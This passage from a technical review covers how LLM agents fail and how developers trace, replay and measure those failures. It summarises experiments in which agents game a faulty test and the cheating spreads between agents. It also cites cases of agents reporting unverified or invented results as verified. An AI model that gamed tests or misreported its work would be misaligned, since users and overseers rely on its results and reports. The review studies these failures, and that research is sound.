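After a first mistake, agents in the September study still solved 72% of software engineering tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks, which here means terminal work on Terminal-Bench rather than using a graphical interface. The software agents recovered more often even though they were worse at noticing their mistakes, which they missed in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the better recovery to feedback from the environment. A failing test can reveal an error the agent overlooked, and a passing test can confirm the fix. Terminal tasks often provide no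 equivalent check, so an agent may know that something is wrong but be unable to tell whether its fix worked.

Agents solved software tasks more often than terminal tasks even when they made no marked mistake, so part of the difference is not due to recovery. The published counts imply that roughly 77% of software runs without a marked mistake succeeded, compared with 52% of terminal runs without one. Runs with a marked mistake had success rates about 5 percentage points lower in software and 33 points lower in terminal work. The larger drop in terminal work fits the feedback explanation, but it would also appear if agents made most of their mistakes on the harder terminal tasks.

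Within each type of task, agents recovered about as often whether or not they had noticed the mistake. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs either way. (These figures come from a separate analysis, so they don't match the 72% exactly.) Terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. Pooling the two types of task would wrongly suggest that noticing a mistake makes recovery less likely, because agents noticed more often in terminal work, where recovery was rare anyway. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery findings directional because the samples were smaller.

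*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) gives more direct experimental evidence that agents rely on error messages. The experiment used six models and 24 tool-using tasks, and added one fault to some runs. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Others returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, 58.8% of runs with a wrong value, and 26.8% of runs with no added fault. Wrong values therefore raised the rate by only 32 percentage points, about half the effect of explicit errors. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference.

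Kraishan also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally well. The experiment provides little evidence about repairing damage that has already spread, because the wrong-value fault changed only what the tool reported, not the underlying data.

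### Failed runs that end quietly

The last step of a failed run is often a poor place to look for the problem. In the September study, annotators labeled the last step correct in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs (70.7% for software and 87.6% for terminal work). For example, an agent may correctly save a file whose contents have been wrong since step 5.

The labeling rules push these figures up. About 50% of failed software runs and 43% of failed terminal runs had no step marked wrong, so they necessarily ended on a correct one. The definition implies that the published figures include these runs. If so, among failed runs with a marked mistake, about 78% in terminal work and 41% in software ended on a correct step, which means such endings are still common in software but no longer the majority.

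*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, shows a similar pattern with a different measure. About 75% of the failures it recorded were wrong results without an explicit error, and about 25% were explicit failures. A run that ends without an error can still have warnings in its trace, such as the error message in the git example that pointed to the wrong folder.

### Evidence that no agent used

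*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looked for such warnings in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 were from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs on research questions. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each trace and filling in a 38-field form according to a written protocol. The study did not measure how well these records agree with human annotation of the same fields. In the Who&When runs, Claude's choice of the originating step was within one step of an existing human label 59% of the time, although the two labels were not meant to mark exactly the same thing.

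In the Who&When runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common origin was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%). In another 26%, an agent asserted something it had never observed, such as a lookup it had not performed, or passed a placeholder to a tool as if it were a real value.

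In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already present when the error occurred. In 41 of the 68 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. These two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

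Even when agents responded to a problem, they usually kept the assumption that had caused it. An agent stuck in a loop typically made a new plan that changed its next action but not the assumption, so the loop returned in another form. Li and colleagues found a related pattern in coding agents. In solved runs, 30% of steps made a correct change and 22% were ineffective, compared with 21% and 40% in unsolved runs. The agents' searching and reading was only slightly less useful in unsolved runs, so they were still finding relevant information but making less use of it.

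The 88% figure covers only failed runs. As with recovery, this sample leaves out the cases in which an agent used contrary evidence and succeeded, so the figure doesn't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. The evidence also looks clearer to an annotator who knows that the answer was wrong than to an agent in the middle of a task. To find the overall rate, researchers would have to apply the same protocol to successful runs.

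### Failures with no single turning point

Not every run fails because of one decisive error. The September study's counts show how many runs don't fit that pattern, though two of the counts were reconstructed from the study's percentages.

| | A step marked wrong | No step marked wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solved | 343 | about 810 |
| Failed | about 780 | 588 |

About 43% of the failed runs had no step that met the definition of a mistake. Rahman and colleagues call these diffuse failures and say they build up gradually over several weak decisions. On their own, the labels show only that no step was clearly wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, not that weak decisions accumulated.

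The July study, by contrast, identified a decisive error in every failed run, although it used the same benchmark and many runs from the same collection. Much of this difference may come from how the two studies treat hindsight. Suppose an agent chooses a plausible software library that later turns out not to do the job. An annotator who knows how the run ended can call this the decisive error, but under the September study's rule it isn't a mistake, because the choice was reasonable when the agent made it. Some diffuse failures may therefore have a single turning point that nobody could have recognised at the time.

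*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) argues that runs fail through gradual drift. It compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs by other model families, then measured how closely each run matched the list. Successful and failed runs showed no detectable difference in the first half, but a gap appeared by the three-quarter mark and had widened by the end. Calling a tool outside the list raised the chance of another such call at the next step by 22.7 percentage points.

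Lee concludes that these failures don't come from a single wrong decision early in the run. But the measure records only which tools an agent used, not what it did with them. An agent that searches for the wrong customer uses the same tool as one that searches for the right customer, and may turn to unusual tools only later, when the consequences appear. A decisive early error could therefore produce the same late gap.

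A run's failure can also have several independent causes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) allows several labels for one failed run, such as a forgotten constraint and a false assumption. In 34 of the 95 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure. A benchmark that names one cause per run needs a rule for choosing it. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests robot agents on laboratory experiments, chooses the earlier of two causes if that cause alone would have made the run fail. But if either fault alone would have ruined the run, correcting just one would not have saved it, so the run has no decisive error in the strict sense, even though the benchmark names one.

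## How errors pass from one agent to another

An agent that works alone usually still has the evidence behind its mistakes in its input. In the git run, the silent command from step 2 was still there at step 23. When one agent hands work to another, the receiver often gets only a message or a file that states a conclusion. It doesn't see the failed searches and guesses behind the conclusion, so it tends to treat the conclusion as fact. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that an invented fact or a misrouted message can spread over several rounds and hide the original cause.

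### Two bad handoffs

Some handoffs go wrong because an agent leaves out information another agent needs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor agent that relied on a phone agent to log in to a service. The phone agent didn't tell the supervisor what format the username had to take, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and eventually the task failed too. Either agent could have prevented this with one more message. Someone who read only the supervisor's side of the exchange would see repeated rejected logins without the reason for them.

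In other handoffs, an agent passes on something false. In a made-up example, a lead agent asks a search agent for a company's revenue. The annual report fails to load, and the search agent invents a figure, writing "$4.2 million, according to the annual report". A writer agent copies the figure into a draft, and a checker compares the draft with the search agent's notes. The checker approves the figure because the two copies match, and the next agent receives it as verified. To catch the error, the checker would have had to open the annual report.

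*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that failed in a similar way. Its later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found substantial evidence.

Most errors that cross a handoff probably begin inside a single agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 71 of its 95 failed multi-agent runs to the goals, plans, evidence or memory that an agent was working from. It traced only 11 to messages, delegation or other coordination records, and in ten of those the fault was already there when the team took on the task.

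### The MAST taxonomy

To learn which failures are common in multi-agent systems, Cemri and colleagues had expert annotators read about 150 traces and built failure categories from what the annotators found. Annotators then labeled samples independently, compared their labels and revised the definitions until they agreed. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups.

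A language model then used these definitions to label 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Its agreement with the human annotators was lower, at 0.77. A trace can have several labels, and the percentages below are shares of all labels.

| Group | Failure modes | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| System design | Repeats steps (15.7%), doesn't know when to stop (12.4%), disobeys the task specification (11.8%), loses conversation history (2.8%), disobeys its role (1.5%) | 44% |
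| Misalignment between agents | Acts against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifts off the task (7.4%), fails to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarts the conversation (2.2%), ignores another agent's input (1.9%), withholds information (0.9%) | 32% |
| Task verification | Verifies incorrectly (9.1%), verifies incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stops too early (6.2%) | 24% |

The shares apply to these frameworks and the models they used in 2025 or earlier, and have changed between versions of the paper. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that each keep a private context, argues that three MAST modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) depend on a shared process and so don't arise in such teams. But other problems get worse, including "scope distortion", whose nearest equivalent in MAST is disobeying the task specification.

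### Why a label doesn't identify the origin

The two failure modes that most directly describe a bad handoff, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 3% of the labels. Bad handoffs may be more common than that, because the labels describe what an agent visibly did, and Cemri and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can have different causes. When an agent acts without a fact it needed, the repair depends on whether another agent withheld the fact, the agent itself ignored it, or the harness dropped it from the context.

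The label that fits a failure may not identify where it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, about a repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", messaged the wrong colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. "Repeats steps" would be a fair label for those turns, but stopping the agent after ten identical turns would save time without getting the developer the repository.

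Some errors don't start in any agent. The same study scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the directing agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, a failure that none of MAST's modes cover.

Researchers can inject faults deliberately, so that they know where an error started and can follow its effects. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) contrasts MAST, which sorts failures that have already happened, with MAS-FIRE, a test method that injects 15 types of fault, including ambiguous instructions and blind trust in another agent. However, injected faults may not resemble the ones that occur naturally.

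### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up ways of working from one another. The best experimental evidence is Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It is easy to detect, which makes it convenient for studying how behaviour spreads, although it isn't an honest mistake.

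Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

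Those figures come from live teams, so they probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. A problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. Adding one to a record that had none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. The instructions probably explain gpt-5.6-luna's high starting rate. Among agents with no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this.

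Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the first problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

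An agent that inherits a false revenue figure has no sign that anything is wrong, whereas Vaid's agents had the rule in front of them and could run the faulty test themselves. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so it took from its teammate a method, or a sense that the method was allowed. There is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters. But a cheat with no author or label also raised cheating among lone agents, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

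False facts and cheats need different repairs. Marking a fact as false reduces the harm it does, but the next agent can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Starting a new conversation helped more. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A false fact in those notes could easily have passed to the new agent. Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test, so we don't know whether careless habits, such as skipping a check, spread as easily.

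### Error amplification by architecture

How agents are connected may affect how far errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. The study covered 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

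In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns the work, cross-checks the results and combines them. Agents in a decentralised team debate one another, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct contact between agents.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are trace-level estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the traces. They don't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues also report a task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The table gives this ratio, calculated from the paper's average success rates.

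| Architecture | Average success | Task-level ratio | Trace-level amplification | Average turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The ratio for independent teams, for example, is (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466), or 1.18, so they failed about a fifth more often than a single agent. The other teams failed about as often as a single agent.

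The trace-level figure for independent teams is hard to interpret because their agents never communicate, and the paper's error counts include no coordination failures for them. Trace-level amplification by itself also had no detectable effect on success after Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency. The task-level ratio is a better basis for choosing an architecture.

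### When a second agent catches errors

Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. But centralised teams needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded no more often on average, which suggests that the burden of coordination roughly cancelled out the benefit of checking.

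The average combines very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. Agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, and the coordinator could then combine their findings. On planning tasks in Minecraft, centralised teams succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 57% for a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the first two jobs were redundant, and used up its budget on messages.

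Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the effect behind it was not statistically reliable once they accounted for having only six benchmarks. Extra agents also don't always help below the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded 34% of the time and a centralised team 28%.

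A checker also needs something to check against besides the sender's own account. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled, but a chess program that compiles can still allow illegal moves. When they added a check against the task's overall goal to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, its success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points.

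*Maat* (2026) proposes using ordinary software to check each handoff, for example to confirm that required fields are present and that names agree across messages. These checks could have caught the missing username format if it had been a required field, but they would have passed the invented revenue figure, which was present and consistent everywhere. A checker built on the same model as the sender may also make the same mistakes.

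A second agent can make things worse. In another forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that more scaffolding (software and structure around the model) did not consistently improve reliability.

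The timing of a warning also matters. In Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate could post a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before acceptance. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also stop agents from copying them, but Vaid did not test this.

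## Why a failed run cannot simply be run again

Programmers usually start debugging a crash by reproducing it, but an agent that failed once may take a different route on the second run and succeed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, gave several models the same expense-reimbursement task three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A failure may come from a defect, an unlucky sample, the environment or a mix of these, as Huo and colleagues point out, and a developer can't tell which from one rerun.

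### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation between runs is the random draw of each token. The model gives every possible token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Lowering T shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, yet the same prompt often still produces different outputs.

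*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI lab Thinking Machines, explains why the same request can produce different results. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because rounding discards the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the fast routines that run the model may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Willison (2025) quotes the article's main conclusion, that results vary because the load on the server varies. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

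In the lab's test at temperature zero, 1,000 attempts at one prompt produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a commentary on the research. When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all the answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can also use such routines.

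The files and web pages an agent reads can also change between runs. Khanal and colleagues started every run from a fresh copy of its files and kept most tasks off the network. Their web research tasks used live pages, so they scored those answers loosely enough to allow for changes to the pages. A failed run can also change the conditions for a rerun. In the git example, an agent restarted on the same machine would find a half-built website in /app.

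Some outcomes depend on timing. *ContractBench* (2026) ran agents against a simulated clock, and 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result in every run. Most of the variation came from a few tasks with tight time limits or limits on how often the agent could call a tool. Three matching results are weak evidence that a task is stable, though, because an agent with a 10% chance of failing on each run would still produce them 73% of the time.

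When agents work in parallel, the result can also depend on which one finishes first. For example, two subagents might each research a supplier, with the harness passing their reports to a lead agent in the order they arrive. If one website is slow on the rerun, the reports may arrive in the opposite order. The lead agent then has a different prompt and may choose a different supplier. If both subagents save their notes to the same file, whichever finishes last may overwrite the other's work.

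Finally, a provider can change a model, or the software that runs it, without changing the model's name. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists such updates among the reasons that commercial services don't guarantee identical outputs. Its experiments used a fixed model version where the provider offered one, and compared methods on the same day so that an update was less likely to affect only one of them.

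### How one token separates two runs

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that not every model call needs to be repeatable, as long as the differences between runs don't affect anything the process depends on. For example, two search commands with different wording are harmless if they return the same files. But an agent's later steps build on what it wrote earlier, so a difference that looks harmless can grow.

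Two runs rarely stay identical for long. Suppose at every position the model gives one token a 99% chance and another a 1% chance. Two runs then pick the same token 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²), so they have only a 14% chance of still matching after 100 tokens.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how repeated runs of the same task differ, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports and requests. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times on each task, for a total of 60,000 runs. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, the median pair of runs at its usual temperature first differed at token 5. Even at temperature zero, the median pair differed by token 56.

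One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to modify a class called Paginator, and two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. They diverged at token 94, where the first agent planned to search for the Paginator class and the second planned to check the Django source code. The first agent guessed which file it needed and searched only there. It guessed correctly but inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second agent searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

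Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the split at token 94. A single pair of runs can't establish this, because the runs could vary at every later token too. The first agent had the right file open and might have put the code in the right place on another attempt.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make benchmark scores steadier, and it sometimes made the agent worse. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, while a larger model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a fault repeatable may therefore be debugging an agent that behaves differently from the one in use.

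A model server that always returned the same output for the same prompt would help a developer reproduce a particular failure, but it wouldn't show how often the fault occurs. A small change to the prompt, such as a new date, could still cause the next run to take different steps.

### What a trace must hold

Since a rerun may not repeat the failure, the developer needs a trace complete enough to reconstruct what happened.

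| What to record | What it allows a developer to check |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether two runs used the same model in the same way |
| Full input to the model at each step | What the model could see, including any summary the harness had written |
| Tool calls and results | Whether the agent misread a result or received a wrong one |
| Start and end times | Which of two parallel agents acted first |
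| Files and other state | What a command would have found at that moment |

The final answer and the list of commands aren't enough to diagnose a failed run. In the git run, the command's empty output did not reveal the mistake at step 2, but a record of the current folder would have. In the Codex bug where a summary left out the agent's own edits, the important evidence was the shortened input, which a log of the original conversation would not contain.

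Storing the full prompt at every step wastes space, because most of each prompt repeats the last one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 100 full prompts contain about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A harness can store just the additions, as long as it also saves the complete new prompt whenever it shortens the conversation. It can also save the changes to files after each step. It usually can't copy an outside database or website, so the stored tool result may be the only evidence of what was there.

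### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Long logs are hard to search. *Building an internal agent* describes a system that at first printed messages to a cloud service's log, which many of the engineer's colleagues couldn't find. The next version posted each run's settings and tools in a chat channel with a link to the log, but answering basic questions still meant reading through the log. The engineer then switched to a tool that displays each operation as a separate record, and called this "a massive improvement".

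Such a record is called a span. It has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labeled values, and it can sit inside a larger span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for data about running software, shows how this works for agents in *Inside the LLM Call*. The outer span, "invoke_agent", covers the agent's whole response. It contains a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. A subagent's spans can sit inside those of the agent that started it, so a developer can follow a task from one agent to the next.

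OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the values in these spans standard names, so that different tools can read the same trace. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. For example, a request for "gpt-4" might return a response from "gpt-4-0613". Comparing the second field across runs can reveal a change of version, but not an update that keeps the same name. Other fields record the temperature and the seed, a number that sets the random draws. The conventions describe requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

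By default, the spans omit most of what a developer needs to reconstruct a run. They contain model names, durations and token counts, but prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results are optional because they may contain private data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes search queries and retrieved documents optional too. For the git run, a default trace would show that a tool ran at step 2 and how long it took, but not the command or its empty output. The agent conventions have no standard field for the state of the files, so a developer has to save that separately.

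A trace may have gaps even with content capture switched on. In a post for CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, engineers who run agents in production recommend sending spans in the background so that a broken tracing service doesn't stop the agent, but some spans may then be lost. They also remove sensitive data from tool outputs before logging them. If the removed text affected the agent's next action, the trace no longer contains the input that produced that action.

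The conventions are still changing. Datadog (2026), a monitoring company, reported in June that OpenTelemetry had moved them to a separate repository so they could develop at their own pace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found that the new repository had no official release as of August 21 and was still marked "Development". Companies are adopting the format anyway. In October, Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described a test in which agents write the code that makes other frameworks produce these spans, and engineers review that code.

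### Exact replay

With a complete trace, a developer can replay the run exactly. The harness runs as before, but whenever it would call the model or a tool, it receives the stored output instead, which removes random variation. Replaying a run also costs little and won't send the same email or charge the same customer twice.

Exact replay is most useful for finding faults in the harness. The model response that triggers a harness bug might not recur for hundreds of new runs, but replay reproduces it every time. If a developer changes how the harness builds prompts, replay also shows the first step where the new prompt differs from the recorded one.

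From that step on, the stored outputs no longer show what the agent would do, because the model produced them in response to a different input. If a developer replays the git run but puts the agent in the correct folder at step 2, the replay will still return the stored message at step 23 that the folder is not a repository, although it now is one. To find out what would happen after the change, the developer has to run the model and tools again from the changed step, which brings back the random variation. Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks offer little support for controlling, replaying or even logging the random parts of a run.

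### A fault as a failure rate

Any single run can go well or badly by chance, so a developer should measure how often a fault occurs. Suppose it appears in 20% of runs, and the developer tries a fix. If the fix does nothing, each new run still has an 80% chance of being clean, and the chance of n clean runs in a row is 0.8^n. Five clean runs in a row would happen 33% of the time. The chance first drops below 5% at 14 runs (4.4%).

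For a fault with rate f, the number of clean runs needed is the smallest whole number above ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f), or roughly 3/f when f is small.

| Fault rate | Clean runs needed | Chance of 14 clean runs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 0.006% |
| 20% | 14 | 4.4% |
| 10% | 29 | 23% |
| 5% | 59 | 49% |
| 1% | 299 | 87% |

Fourteen clean runs are good evidence against a fault rate of 20% but not against one of 5%, so a fix that only makes a fault rarer can easily look like one that removes it.

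The chance that a fix worked, given 14 clean runs, also depends on how likely it was to work beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. If only one in ten of a developer's attempted fixes removes the fault and the rest do nothing, there is a 28% chance that the fault is still there after 14 clean runs.

Measuring a partial improvement takes far more runs. To tell a failure rate p₁ from a lower rate p₂, a developer needs about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)² runs of each version. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when the two rates are the same (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size (the power). Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200 runs of each version, and telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300.

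These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that nothing else has changed. If a developer tests the old version one week and the new version the next, an unannounced model update could account for the whole difference in results. Alternating between the two versions reduces this risk. Counting all failures may also hide that a fix worked, because a run can fail for an unrelated reason.

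Researchers who compare agents on a benchmark can spread their runs over many tasks. In the main experiment of *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), each configuration attempted each task once, so any single result may be due to chance, but the totals over all tasks are more reliable. Totals still vary between runs: when Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the full benchmark, the gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6 percentage points. They calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of the full benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

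### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures of an agent's performance over repeated runs are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For p = 0.8 and k = 8, pass@8 is 99.9997% and pass^8 is 17%.

The right measure depends on whether failed runs can be discarded. If a coding agent can make eight attempts and a reliable test can identify a correct one, pass@8 is the relevant measure. If the agent instead serves eight customers with one run each, the relevant measure is pass^8, the chance that all eight get what they asked for.

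Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the two measures from m runs of a task, c of which succeeded, by considering every possible choice of k runs. The estimate of pass^k is the share of choices that contain only successes, C(c, k)/C(m, k), and the estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one, 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%, close to the 64% expected for p = 0.8. But the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2%, and with 9 successes it would be 20%. Ten runs of one task are too few to estimate pass^8, although the errors tend to cancel out in an average over many tasks.

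The simple formulas fail when applied to an average over easy and hard tasks, as with GPT-4o on τ-bench. The table shows this for two results from Bjarnason and colleagues.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 if equally hard | pass^5 | pass^5 if equally hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |

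Retrying helps much less than the formula predicts, because some tasks fail nearly every time. DeepSWE-preview failed all five attempts on 47% of tasks, succeeded in all five on 15.5%, and had mixed results on the other 37%. These proportions vary by model. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93 of 100 database tasks, including 28 that it failed every time. Two other models had consistent outcomes on 78 or 79 tasks.

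A task that always fails is easier to debug because every rerun produces another failed trace, though the mistake may differ. When a task fails only sometimes, the developer can compare failed runs with successful ones. But the first difference between two traces is rarely the cause of the failure, because most pairs of runs diverge within the first few dozen tokens, whether they succeed or not.

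## Finding the responsible step by reading the trace

Comparing a failed run with a successful one rarely isolates the cause, so developers often have to read the failed trace by itself, which is slow. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling 184 failed runs for a public benchmark, or about 27 minutes per run. Many researchers have therefore tried having a language model read the trace and name the agent and step responsible for the failure.

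### What makes an error decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally define the decisive error in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They treat a run τ as a sequence of states and actions in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. When agent i makes a mistake at step t, τ′ is the run that results from replacing that action with a correct one, keeping all the earlier steps and letting the later ones change. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is taken as the decisive error.

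The result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes almost every first mistake decisive. In the earlier example, an agent recovered from a mistake at step 3 but failed because of an unrelated one at step 12. If someone corrects step 3 and also makes every later action correct, the run succeeds, so step 3 is decisive. If the agent continues as usual after the correction, it will probably still make the mistake at step 12, so only step 12 is decisive. Later work mostly uses the second reading. The definition in *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, lets the later steps adapt to the correction but doesn't require them to be right.

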